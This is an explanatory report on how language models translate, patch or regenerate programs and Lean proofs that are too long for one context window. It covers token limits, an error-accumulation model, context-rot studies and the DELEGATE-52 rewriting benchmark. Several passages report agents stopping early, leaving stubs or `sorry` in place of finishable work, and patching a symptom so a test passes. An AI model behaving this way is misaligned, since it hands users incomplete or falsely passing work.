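# How language models transform programs and proofs too long for their context: chunking, checking and whole-artefact regeneration

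## Context windows, long artefacts and the ways of dividing the work

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes text in reply. People now use such models to translate business software out of an ageing programming language, move a library from one language to another, shorten a mathematical proof, or formalise one (rewrite it so that a computer can check every step). The whole program or proof, here called the artefact, may run to tens of thousands of lines and occasionally to millions, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Somebody therefore has to decide how to divide the work, what to check along the way and how to put the results back together.

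In this report, a transformation produces a new version of an artefact that must keep the original's meaning. For a program, this usually means giving the same outputs for the same inputs, and for a proof, it means still proving the same theorem.

### Tokens, windows and output limits

Models process text in tokens, units that are often a short word or part of a longer one. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a Gemini token at about four characters, and 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words. Code tends to use more tokens than prose of the same length, because brackets, operators and invented names split into small fragments.

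The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that a model can attend to at once, and it restricts how much of an artefact the model can read in one go. Developers usually also set a much lower limit on how many tokens a model may write in a single reply, which determines how much of the artefact it can rewrite at once.

In late 2026 the leading developers all offer windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* (20 November 2026) lists a window of 1 million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 for each of its latest models, including Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. AI Toolbox (2026), a company that sells browser extensions for chatbots, lists a window of 1,048,576 tokens for Google's Gemini 4 models, with replies of up to 65,536 tokens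 by default. Users can apparently raise that default, since 杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* that Gemini 4 Argon can write up to 1,048,576 tokens. But input, intermediate reasoning and output all share the same window, so a reply of that length would leave no room for the text to be translated.

| Model | Context window | Longest reply | Lines per reply, at 12 tokens a line | Source |
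| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | 10,700 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | 10,700 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,048,576 | 65,536 by default | 5,500 | AI Toolbox |

The limits on input and output have both grown, but at different rates. Google's *Gemini models* lists Gemini 2.0 Flash, last updated in February 2025, with limits of 1,048,576 tokens of input and 8,192 tokens of output, which is under 700 lines of code. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, had the same input limit and eight times the output limit. Other developers started with smaller windows. Among the late-2025 models tested in *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026), Claude 4.5 Opus had a window of 200,000 tokens and GPT-5.2 had one of 400,000. Methods designed in 2024 or 2025 often divide the work into smaller pieces than a current model's window requires.

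These figures apply when programmers access the models directly. Consumer apps can allow much less. AI Toolbox reports a limit of 32,000 tokens in the Gemini app for people without a paid plan. Simons (2026), in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*, reports complaints that chats fall well short of a million tokens even on the paid plans that advertise that many.

### How many windows a long proof fills

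To compare the length of artefacts with context windows, this section assumes 12 tokens per line. That is a guess at a typical line of code or formal proof, not a measurement. It corresponds to about 48 characters by Google's rule of four characters per token. At that rate, a million-token window holds about 83,000 lines.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's model Claude, and its two versions are useful reference points for size. The first release has about 17.4 million lines, and a version posted five days later has 76,000. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The small version is 912,000 tokens long, which nearly fills a one-million-token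 window, while the large one is about 209 million tokens long and would take about 209 windows.

The assumed rate could easily be off by a factor of two or three. In the advertising that Simons describes, Google equates a million tokens with 30,000 lines of code, or 33 tokens a line. That is probably too many for most code, since such a line would have more than 130 characters by Google's own rule for converting tokens to characters, but mathematical notation might bring a formal proof closer to that rate. At 33 tokens a line, the small proof would need two and a half windows and the large one about 580. Whether the small proof fits in one window therefore depends on the assumed rate, while the large one would not fit at any plausible rate.

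A model may also be unable to rewrite an artefact in full even when it fits in the context window. At 12 tokens a line, the 76,000-line proof would fit in GPT-6 Astra's input allowance with 10,000 tokens to spare for instructions. The model could then write back about 10,700 lines, a seventh of the proof, before reaching its reply limit. Continuing in the same conversation would add that reply to the input, which would then exceed the allowance. Rewriting an artefact at its original length takes roughly twice its size in tokens, because the model has to both read it and write it. A million-token window therefore has room to read and rewrite only about 41,000 lines, even with no separate cap on replies.

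Price and reliability can make it worth dividing the work well before an artefact fills the context window. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles that rate for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens. Reading the small proof once in a single request would cost about $18, and reading the large one once, in pieces short enough to avoid the surcharge, would cost about $2,100. Models also become less reliable as their input grows, even when it fits in the window, an effect that Zeng and colleagues and others call context rot.

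### Three strategies on one small program

An invented example is a Python program for a guesthouse. Its three functions all rely on one data structure, the booking, which consists of a room, a start day and an end day.

```python
def book(room, day, nights):
    return (room, day, day + nights)

def cost(booking, rate):
    room, start, end = booking
    return (end - start) * rate

def clash(a, b):
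    if a[0] == "dormitory":
        return False
    return a[0] == b[0] and a[1] < b[2] and b[1] < a[2]
```

A guest who arrives on day 10 for three nights gets the booking (room, 10, 13). The end day, 13, is the day of departure, when the room is free again. This convention appears nowhere in the code, but every function depends on it. The task is to translate the program into Java.

One strategy is to give the model each function as a separate chunk. This works for an artefact of any length, since no chunk has to be large. Suppose that the model, translating `book` alone, creates a Java type for bookings in which "end" is the last night of the stay. For a stay on nights 10, 11 and 12, the new `book` returns 10 and 12, and it passes a test of whether the booking covers those three nights. In another session, the model faithfully translates `cost` as end minus start, which treats "end" as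 the day of departure. This function also passes its test, which uses a booking typed in by hand (10 to 13, three nights). Together, the two functions charge the guest for two nights instead of three. The code still compiles, because "end" is an integer under either meaning.

A second strategy is to keep a full draft and repair it with patches, which are edits that specify only the lines to change. After each patch, a checker runs. A checker is any program that accepts or rejects output, such as a compiler or a test suite. Correcting one line of a 76,000-line proof with a patch takes a few dozen tokens of output, instead of 912,000 for the whole proof. But a patch can remove the symptom and leave the cause. Suppose the joined Java program fails a test that expects three nights at 100 to cost 300. The model changes `cost` to count nights as end minus start plus one, and the test passes. `cost`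 now treats the end as the last night of the stay, but `clash` still treats it as the day of departure. If one guest has the room for nights 10 to 12 and another asks for night 12 alone, stored as 12 to 12, `clash` compares 12 with 12 and finds no overlap. The program then gives both guests the same room for night 12, and no test in the suite covers this case.

The remaining option is whole-artefact regeneration, in which the model rewrites everything, either in one output or under one plan that may change how the program is divided. The model can then choose one meaning for "end" and use it in all three functions. But it may also drop code that the program needs. The new version might be shorter and cleaner but lack the two lines about the dormitory, where guests share the room and bookings never clash. All three functions would still be present, and every test on ordinary rooms would pass.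 A reader would spot the gap in a dozen lines, but comparing old and new line by line is of little use when there are 50,000 lines and most have legitimately changed. The output limit also constrains this strategy the most, because the model has to write every line again, including those that needed no change.

In practice people mix the three. A team may regenerate the overall design, translate the parts as chunks and finish with patches.

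An output is complete if every required part of the source has a finished counterpart in it, not a stub or placeholder. The version without the dormitory rule is incomplete. An output is robust if it keeps working under inputs, edits or tool versions that nobody used to produce it. The patched version is complete because it has a counterpart for every line of the original, but it is not robust because it fails on an input outside its tests. A local check tests one piece against its own specification and assumes the rest is correct, while a global check tests the assembled artefact. In the guesthouse example, the local checks passed, and a global check showed that something was wrong but not where.

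*Scalable, Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects using Large Language Models* (Zhang, David and colleagues, 2025) describes a mistake similar to the slip over the end day. The paper presents Oxidizer, a tool that translates programs from the language Go to Rust. Oxidizer splits a project into functions, type definitions and global variables, records in a dependency graph which of them rely on which others, and translates each piece after the pieces it relies on. In the paper's running example, simplified from banking software, a data type contains a list that may be absent. A model translated it into a Rust type in which the list is always present, and the result compiled. The model then came to a function that checks whether the list is absent. It could not express that check with the faulty type, so it wrote a check of whether every number in the list is non-zero. An ordinary test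 would expose the fault only at this point, and the fault would seem to be in the function rather than the type.

Zhang and colleagues address this by making the local checks stricter and running them earlier. Before translating, Oxidizer runs the original program's tests and logs each function's inputs and outputs. As soon as the model has translated a type, the tool checks that logged values of the old type convert into the new one, which catches the missing "absent" case immediately. Later it compares each translated function with the logged behaviour of the original. In the guesthouse example, the conversion check would pass because integers convert to integers. The behaviour comparison would catch the error because the log would show `book` returning 13 where the translation returns 12. The logs can therefore capture a convention that nobody wrote down, but only for functions that the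 original tests run.

On eight projects, the largest with 9,700 lines and 780 functions, Oxidizer's output reliably compiled, and the comparison confirmed an average of 73% of the functions. The other functions were unconfirmed but not necessarily wrong. At 12 tokens a line, the largest project is under 120,000 tokens and would fit in any of the windows in the table above, but Zhang and colleagues divided the code because earlier methods had succeeded less often on code longer than about 100 lines.

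### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to verify it. Lean, the most relevant one here, is also a programming language, and its proofs look much like code. The author states a theorem and then supplies a proof, often using commands that search for the individual steps. These commands are large pieces of software and may have faults, but the faults do little harm because whatever the commands produce goes to the kernel, a small part of Lean that only checks whether proofs are valid.

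Lean also allows an author to postpone a proof by writing the word `sorry` in its place:

```lean
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  sorry
```

The theorem `swap` states that the order of addition does not matter for natural numbers, but the placeholder `sorry` stands in for its proof. Lean compiles the file with a warning and lets other theorems use `swap` as if it were proved. This helps with dividing work, because an author can state a hundred intermediate results (lemmas), leave `sorry` under each and hand them out separately. A `sorry` is the plainest sign that a proof is incomplete, but searching a theorem's own text for it is not enough, because the theorem may depend on a lemma that contains one. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists everything that a theorem ultimately assumes, including any `sorry`.

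Dividing work into chunks is safer in Lean than in ordinary programs. Once the kernel has accepted a lemma, other proofs depend only on its statement, not on how it was proved. But the kernel cannot check whether a statement or definition means what its author intended. If a shared definition of "prime number" mistakenly includes 1, the kernel will correctly verify theorems about the wrong set of numbers.

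### How errors accumulate

If an artefact has n pieces and the model gets each one wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all are right is (1−p)^n. With 1,000 pieces and p = 0.05, this is about 5 in 10^23. The chance of an error-free result therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of pieces. Zhang and colleagues put this less exactly, writing that the probability of errors grows exponentially with the amount of code.

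Now add a checker that catches a fraction c of the wrong pieces and never rejects a right one. A single attempt at a piece can end in three ways:

- the piece is right and the checker accepts it, with probability 1−p;
- the piece is wrong and the checker accepts it anyway, with probability p(1−c);
- the piece is wrong and the checker rejects it, with probability pc.

After a rejection the model tries again, and it keeps trying until the checker accepts. Only the accepted outcomes remain, and together they have probability 1−pc. The share of accepted pieces that are wrong is therefore

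residual error = p(1−c) / (1−pc),

and the chance that the whole artefact is right is (1 − residual error)^n. For n = 1,000 and p = 0.05:

| Fraction of errors caught (c) | Residual error per piece | Expected wrong pieces | Chance that all are right |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 0 | 5% | 50 | about 5 in 10^23 |
| 0.9 | 0.52% | 5.2 | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.053% | 0.53 | 59% |
| 0.999 | 0.0053% | 0.053 | 95% |

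With a checker that catches nine errors in ten, an artefact of this size will almost certainly contain an error. Raising the catch rate c from 0.9 to 0.99 helps about as much as reducing the model's error rate per piece, p, from 0.05 to 0.005, which gives a 60.5% chance of a correct artefact at c = 0.9. Few retries are needed, since each piece takes 1/(1−pc) attempts on average, or about 1,052 attempts for 1,000 pieces at p = 0.05 and c = 0.99. A process with no local checks that tests the assembled artefact and starts again after each failure would need around 10^22 full attempts. Local checks help because each failure discards only a small piece of work. If errors occur at a steady rate per line, splitting an artefact into chunks without checking them does not improve the odds.

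The formula assumes unlimited retries, each with an independent chance of success, which real projects don't have. Models often repeat a mistake, and Zhang and colleagues found that in a plain piece-by-piece approach the model could become trapped in a loop of repairs, each introducing new errors. If the project limits the number of attempts, it is then left with pieces that have not passed any check, which is a failure of completeness. The formula also assumes that errors in different pieces are independent. This may not hold, because one misunderstanding of the source language can spoil every piece that uses the same feature. For a given p, this clustering makes a flawless result somewhat more likely than the formula predicts, because the errors are concentrated in fewer places. It also means that when the checker cannot detect a certain kind of error, many related errors pass together.

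The formula leaves out errors between pieces, because p is only the probability that a piece fails its own specification. In the guesthouse example, `book` and `cost` both met their specifications, yet the joined program charged for two nights instead of three. Accounting for such errors requires counting links as well as pieces. As an illustration with invented numbers, if each of 1,000 pieces shares a data structure or a convention with three others, there are 1,500 links, and if each link has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mismatch, the chance of no mismatch anywhere is 0.999^1500, or about 22%. That lowers the 59% in the table to about 13%, and a better local checker would not recover the difference unless its specifications also defined what the pieces share. Smaller chunks keep the model's input short but usually create more links, so where the cuts are made can matter as much as the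 size of the chunks.

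## How reliability falls as the input grows

Larger chunks avoid some mismatches between pieces, but they lengthen each input and so expose the model to context rot. Its severity depends on the task. Models have improved considerably since 2025, so the older scores below are better evidence of which tasks cause trouble than of what current models can do.

### Finding a sentence and copying a word

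In a standard test of long inputs, a model must answer a question using one sentence, the needle, hidden in a long document, the haystack. By 2025 the leading models had near-perfect scores on it, partly because the question usually repeats words from the needle. *Context Rot* (2025), a report from Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI applications, tested 18 models without that repeated wording, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

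For each question the researchers wrote eight needles, some close to the question's wording and others related to it mainly in meaning. They placed each needle at 11 positions in haystacks of irrelevant text of eight lengths. Only the amount of irrelevant text changed, so harder questions could not explain a drop in scores. In short haystacks the better models handled even the needles related mainly in meaning. Scores fell as the haystacks grew, and fell faster for those needles. The needle's position made no notable difference.

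Chroma also tested the effect of near-matches to the answer. For a question asking for the best writing advice from a college classmate, it added sentences about advice from a college professor or about the classmate's worst advice. One such sentence lowered scores, four lowered them more, and the effect grew with input length. A large program also has many near-matches, such as functions with similar names or an old routine left beside its replacement.

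Another of the report's tasks is closer to whole-artefact regeneration. The model must exactly reproduce a text in which one word is repeated between 25 and 10,000 times, with a single different word among the copies (one "apples" among many copies of "apple", for example). The task requires no interpretation, but as in any full rewrite, the text in the context window doubles by the end. Accuracy fell with length for every model. Some kept repeating the common word until they reached the output limit, and others stopped short. Models put the odd word in the right place most often when it came near the beginning. Gemini models began to insert text that was not in the input, typically from 500 to 750 words onwards.

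Ten thousand copies of "apple" take up roughly 10,000 tokens, a small fraction of these models' context windows and equivalent to about 830 lines of code at 12 tokens a line. However, a long run of identical words is unusual text, and Chroma turned off or minimized the models' intermediate reasoning. The result shows that exact copying can fail well inside the window, but it does not measure the error rate for code.

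One of the failures suggests a risk for program rewriting, though. At lengths of about 2,500 words and above, Claude Opus 4 often remarked on the odd word before copying, and sometimes asked whether to correct it to fit the pattern. The dormitory rule in the guesthouse program is a similar exception, and a model that removes exceptions while rewriting would delete it.

### Length without a search problem

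A model that answers wrongly from a long text may have missed the relevant passage, or found it and then reasoned badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate these two causes. They took short problems that models usually solve, including school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and small programming tasks, split each into the evidence and the question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between them. In one run the model had to recite the evidence and the question, and any difference from the original counted as a failure. In another it had to solve the problem.

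With inputs lengthened to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as at the original length. But its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2 percentage points.

Reciting a passage on request does not prove that the model used it while solving, since these were separate runs. Two further experiments weaken this objection. In one, Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank space and moved the evidence next to the question. At 30,000 tokens, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral 7B, another small model. In the other, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. This left the same text as in the short version, but with up to 30,000 positions between the evidence and the question. Llama's score fell from 97% to 47% on adding up three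 of 50 listed variables, and from 57.3% to 7.3% on the programming tasks.

Commercial models of the period held up much better. With 30,000 tokens of blank space in the middle of the input, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and none on adding variables, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation test on these models, which occasionally refused to recite. The cleanest evidence for an effect of length alone therefore comes from two small models.

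Their remedy is to have the model recite the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a new, short prompt containing only that evidence. At 26,250 tokens, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o's score on questions about a 32,000-token set of documents rose 4 points to 72.4%. Translating a function with only the definitions it needs works on the same principle. But the second step can't use anything the first leaves out. In the guesthouse program, `clash` is relevant to `book` because the two functions must agree on what the end day means, but nothing in `book` refers to `clash`.

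### Why length might hurt

One proposed cause is that attention spreads over more tokens. At each step a model scores the earlier tokens and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. Suppose that one relevant token has a score of s and that n irrelevant tokens each have a score of zero. The relevant token's weight is then

weight = e^s / (e^s + n).

With s = 10, the relevant token's weight is 69% among 10,000 irrelevant tokens and 2% among a million. To keep its 69% share among a million, it would need a score of about 14.6. Real models combine many such steps and can learn to score tokens more sharply, so this calculation illustrates the problem but doesn't predict how they will perform. Dilution also cannot be the full explanation, because accuracy fell in the masking experiment even though masked tokens get no weight. On the programming tasks, Llama lost more accuracy with masked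 filler (50 points) than with visible blank space (19.4 points).

A second possible explanation is that models see few training examples in which distant tokens depend on each other, so large distances are unfamiliar to them. Du and colleagues favour a similar explanation, and the masking result fits it well, since only distance differed from the short problem. The support is indirect, because they did not retrain a model on longer texts to see whether the fall in accuracy disappeared. Distance between evidence and question also can't explain the whole fall, because accuracy fell even when the two were adjacent.

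Distracting near-matches have the most direct support as a cause of falling reliability, since Chroma added them while keeping the needle and question fixed. Recent text may distract models most. *Mitigating Context Interference for Reliable and Efficient Search Agents* (2026) attributes most of the interference in AI search systems to the most recently retrieved documents. If that also holds for code, deleting old material from the context window would leave the main source of distraction in place.

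### When the model gathers the text itself

Most of these tests give the model a finished text, but a model that ports a large program usually works as an agent, opening files, calling tools and acting on the results in a loop. Everything it reads accumulates in its window. LOCA-bench, published by Zeng and colleagues in February 2026, measures reliability in this setting. It has 15 office-style tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable from course announcements and emails. The instructions stay the same while the environment grows, with more courses, emails and irrelevant material. The environment's size is the number of tokens an agent would have to read to see everything it needs. Each size is tested with 75 runs, and a script checks whether the final state is exactly right.

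| Model | Window | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 200K | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 130K | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Not all of this fall is context rot. When a session outgrew the window, the software discarded the oldest text, which affected Claude and DeepSeek most. This distorts the 128K results less for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, whose sessions averaged 141,000 and 101,000 tokens, far below their limits. A larger environment also creates more opportunities for error. If Claude's 4% failure rate at 8K came from independent errors, and a 16-fold larger environment had 16 times as many opportunities for them, its score at 128K would be 0.96^16, or 52%, even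 with no loss of reliability per item. Claude's actual score was 34%. The same calculation gives under 1% for GPT-5.2, which actually scored 38.7%, so many of that model's errors evidently do not multiply with size. Larger jobs fail more often in this benchmark, but its results don't show precisely how much of this comes from length.

The individual failures are more informative for anyone translating a program. One agent, asked to list every product that met certain criteria, fetched the first 100 of more than 200, found no match and stopped. Another read a machine's vibration value correctly as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. A third ignored an instruction to keep a file's column names. In a port, these would correspond to untranslated modules, altered constants and broken interfaces. For most models, the number of tool calls also levelled off beyond 96K, although the amount left to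 read kept growing.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, found a related pattern in four open models that answer hard questions by searching. As sessions grew longer, the models more often ended by declaring the question unanswerable or giving a wrong answer that they described as unverified, long before their context windows were full. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's sessions ended in one of these two ways. Prompting the model to continue searching reduced this only to 57.8%.

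Hard questions produce long searches, so longer searches would fail more often even without context rot. Xia and colleagues therefore compared sessions with similar proportions of fruitless steps, and the longer ones still generally failed this way more often. They also saw this failure on questions that the same model answered correctly in most of its other attempts. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether this carries over to software development. The equivalent there would be an agent that leaves a stub, or a `sorry` in a Lean proof, in place of a piece it could have finished.

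### What current models still lose

Newer models lose much less accuracy on retrieval tests as the input grows. In MRCR v2, an OpenAI benchmark, the input contains several near-matching requests in the same format, each with its own reply, and the model must return the reply to a particular one, such as the fifth. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March, shows GPT-5.4's scores falling beyond 256,000 tokens. OpenAI reports that, with eight such requests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on inputs of 512,000 to a million, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 96.3%. The loss between the two ranges shrank from 17.7 points to 3.7. The software developer Simon Willison commented that OpenAI may have solved one of the field's persistent problems.

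Reasoning over the whole input has improved less clearly. GraphWalks fills the window with a network of nodes, each with a meaningless name, and asks the model to trace connections outward from a starting node. The score, F1, penalises both missing nodes and wrong ones. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's June system card (2026), reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Chroma pointed out that a longer input in this benchmark also means a larger network, which makes the task itself harder. Length may therefore account for only part of Mythos 5's 12-point fall.

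Tracing connections resembles following calls through a program more than MRCR does. But neither benchmark requires tens of thousands of lines of output, so high scores on them are weak evidence that a model can rewrite a whole artefact without leaving anything out.

### Ways to keep the window small

Developers have several methods for limiting what is in a model's context window during a long session. Compaction replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary. Clearing deletes old tool output, such as the contents of files the agent opened earlier, and some systems delete old reasoning as well. Other methods give the agent files for notes (a memory tool) or report after each step how much of the window remains (context awareness). With programmatic tool calling, the agent writes a script that calls the tools and processes their output, and only the script's final result enters the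 window.

Zeng and colleagues compared these methods in LOCA-bench's 128K environments:

| Method | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| None | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| Clearing tool output | 12.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Clearing old reasoning | 12.0% | 28.0% | 37.3% |
| Compaction | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| Context awareness | 4.0% | 33.3% | 41.3% |
| Memory tool | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
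| Programmatic tool calling | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

With 75 runs per score, a 2.7-point difference is only two runs, so most of the small gains and losses could be chance. The test was also undemanding for compaction and clearing, because for Gemini and GPT-5.2 these methods took effect only above 200,000 tokens, and the average session without them was shorter. Only programmatic tool calling gave all three models a gain of more than 9 points, and it shortened their sessions too. It also raised Claude 4.5 Opus from 34.0% to 40.0%, or to 49.3% with Anthropic's own version of the method.

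Compaction did more in the search study, where Xia and colleagues triggered it early. When GLM-4.7 summarised its BrowseComp sessions at 32,000 tokens, correct answers rose from 33.8% to 49.0% and inconclusive endings fell from 58.2% to 1.4%. Most of that drop was offset by sessions that ran out of steps or space before giving any answer, which rose from none to 41.6%. The average number of tool calls more than doubled. A shorter context kept the model working, which helps only if it is allowed the extra steps.

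What a summary loses is detail whose importance is not yet apparent. An agent that has read the guesthouse program might reduce it to "a booking has a room, a start day and an end day", which is true but omits that the guest leaves on the end day. Later summaries build on earlier ones, and Yao, Huang and colleagues, in *ARC*, warn that passive summarising lets early errors and misplaced emphasis persist. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. In its coding tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier windows for anything the notes missed. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature. (Repeated editing of a document can damage it in a similar way, even without summaries.)

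Clearing removes what the agent's tools returned but keeps its reasoning and the record of its tool calls. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cleared all but the five most recent results and let the agent reopen any page. Tool output made up over 85% of the text in a typical session, and the models paid little attention to the older results. The largest gain was 11.7 points, for a mid-sized model with a good search engine. Stronger models often gained little, and GPT-OSS-120B lost 4.8 points on GAIA, a test of general assistants, apparently because clearing removed evidence it would have used. Zhang, Xu and colleagues say the method helps most when relevant text is present but the model can't yet separate it from the noise, so its value may shrink as models improve. A porting agent can easily reopen a source file if it knows it needs to, but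 the output of a long test run may be slow to recreate.

A more radical option is to keep the artefact out of the context window. In a recursive language model, the input is stored as a value in a programming environment. The model writes code to search it or split it, and can call itself or another model on the parts, each with a fresh context. The length of the artefact then no longer limits what the system can process, and a loop in code will go through all 200 products, whereas an agent reading page by page might stop at 100. Programmatic tool calling in LOCA-bench worked similarly, except that the script handled tool output rather than the whole input.

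The weakness is that the model sees only what its code selects. Suppose it searches for the word `end` to find every part of the guesthouse program that depends on the end day. The search finds `cost` but misses `book`, which computes the end day as `day + nights`, and `clash`, which refers to it only as `a[2]` and `b[2]`. A dependency graph would not connect these functions either, because none of them calls another.

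## Repeated rewriting of whole documents: the DELEGATE-52 experiment

A model that regenerates a whole artefact has to copy every line that should stay the same, and an agent that repairs its own output may do this many times. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much content survives repeated rewriting. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and Python. In the experiment, 19 models made ten edits to each document and undid every one, for a total of 20 interactions.

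### One round trip through a ledger

Scoring an edit normally requires a correct answer for comparison, and writing thousands of these for 52 fields would be expensive. Laban and colleagues used reversible edits instead. The model follows one instruction, then, in a new session with no memory of the original, follows a second instruction that reverses the first. A perfect model would return the original document.

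One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. In one task, the model splits the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in order of date. A much shorter, invented ledger shows what can go wrong:

```text
02 March   Pizza           120.00   food
05 March   Train tickets    48.00   travel
09 March   Snacks           35.00   food
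11 March   Web hosting      20.00   software
```

Suppose the first session leaves out the web hosting and miscopies the price of the train tickets as 84.00. The second session receives only the split files, so it cannot detect either mistake. It returns a tidy ledger with three entries in the right order, one of which has the wrong price.

A program written for each domain then splits both versions into parts and compares them. If every entry counted equally, this ledger would score 50%, because two of its four entries came back intact. The real scoring programs use weights, such as 40% for a recipe's ingredients, 40% for its steps and 20% for its tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but writing it as 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients has no effect. General-purpose measures were much worse at separating real changes from harmless ones. On document pairs of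 similar length, GPT 5.4's similarity ratings explained less than 25% of the variation in the domain-specific scores.

A full run chains ten round trips and compares the final document with the first. The original documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but irrelevant files, called distractors. Most documents come with fewer than ten edits, so most runs repeat some of them.

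A round trip measures how well content survives rather than the quality of each edit, so a superficial edit can score well because it is easy to reverse. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 review a sample of steps. It judged that the models had attempted the instruction in 93.8% of them but had carried out only part of it in 16.7%, so the scores may slightly overstate the models' performance.

The method also assumes that a model's second error rarely cancels its first. This assumption is less safe for translation between programming languages. Python's `//` rounds down, so `-7 // 2` is −4, while Java's `/` rounds towards zero and gives −3. If a model translates `//` as `/` and later translates `/` back as `//`, it restores the Python program exactly, even though its Java version was wrong for negative numbers.

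### Losses over 20 interactions

The similarity score fell by about 25% on average for the three strongest models and by about 50% on average across all 19. These figures don't measure how much text disappeared. The table gives the scores for six of the models and the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure |
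| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The scores after two interactions are the closer comparison for a one-off translation, and the top three models had lost between 3 and 6 points by then. Scores after more interactions matter more for an agent that keeps rewriting the same file. A short test can't replace a long one, because GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions but nearly 16 points apart after 20.

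If GPT 5.4 had kept losing content at the rate of its first round trip, it would have ended at 56% (0.943^10) instead of 71.5%. Repetition probably explains part of the difference. In a smaller test with one set of documents per domain, GPT 5.4 retained 87.1% when it made and reversed the same edit ten times, but only 66.9% when the edits varied. Laban and colleagues conclude that each new type of edit brings its own errors. Losses slowed but continued in longer runs, and GPT 5.4 was below 60% after 100 interactions.

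To test the effect of size, Laban and colleagues cut each of five long documents down to six lengths and gave GPT 5.4 the same edits without distractors. At 1,000 tokens it scored 97.3% after one round trip (two interactions) and 91.4% after ten, while at 10,000 tokens it scored 90.1% and then 59.9%. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. This fivefold increase over ten times as many round trips is slower than steady accumulation, though Laban and colleagues describe it as snowballing. The absolute sizes are more worrying for anyone who wants to regenerate a large artefact, because 10,000 tokens is only 1% of a current million-token window. Chroma's copying test also found failures far inside the window.

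Distractors did little damage at first. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20.

### Rare large failures, and the exception of Python

Most of the loss came from a few bad round trips. For every model, round trips that lost 10 points or more accounted for at least 80% of the total loss, and in between, models often reproduced the document almost perfectly. Accurate results in the first few rounds are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be accurate. This pattern also means that the error formula from the first section, which assumes a fixed and independent error rate for every piece, describes these failures poorly.

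A large failure sounds easy to catch, but that depends on whether the model deleted content or altered it. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting elements. In the invented ledger, the count falls from four entries to three, so deletion accounts for 25 of the 50 points lost and corruption for the other 25. By this method, deletion caused 70–73% of the loss for the weakest models but only 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. Counting the entries or functions in the output would therefore miss most of the damage that the stronger models did. (The method can understate deletion, because an invented entry can make up for a missing one in the count.)

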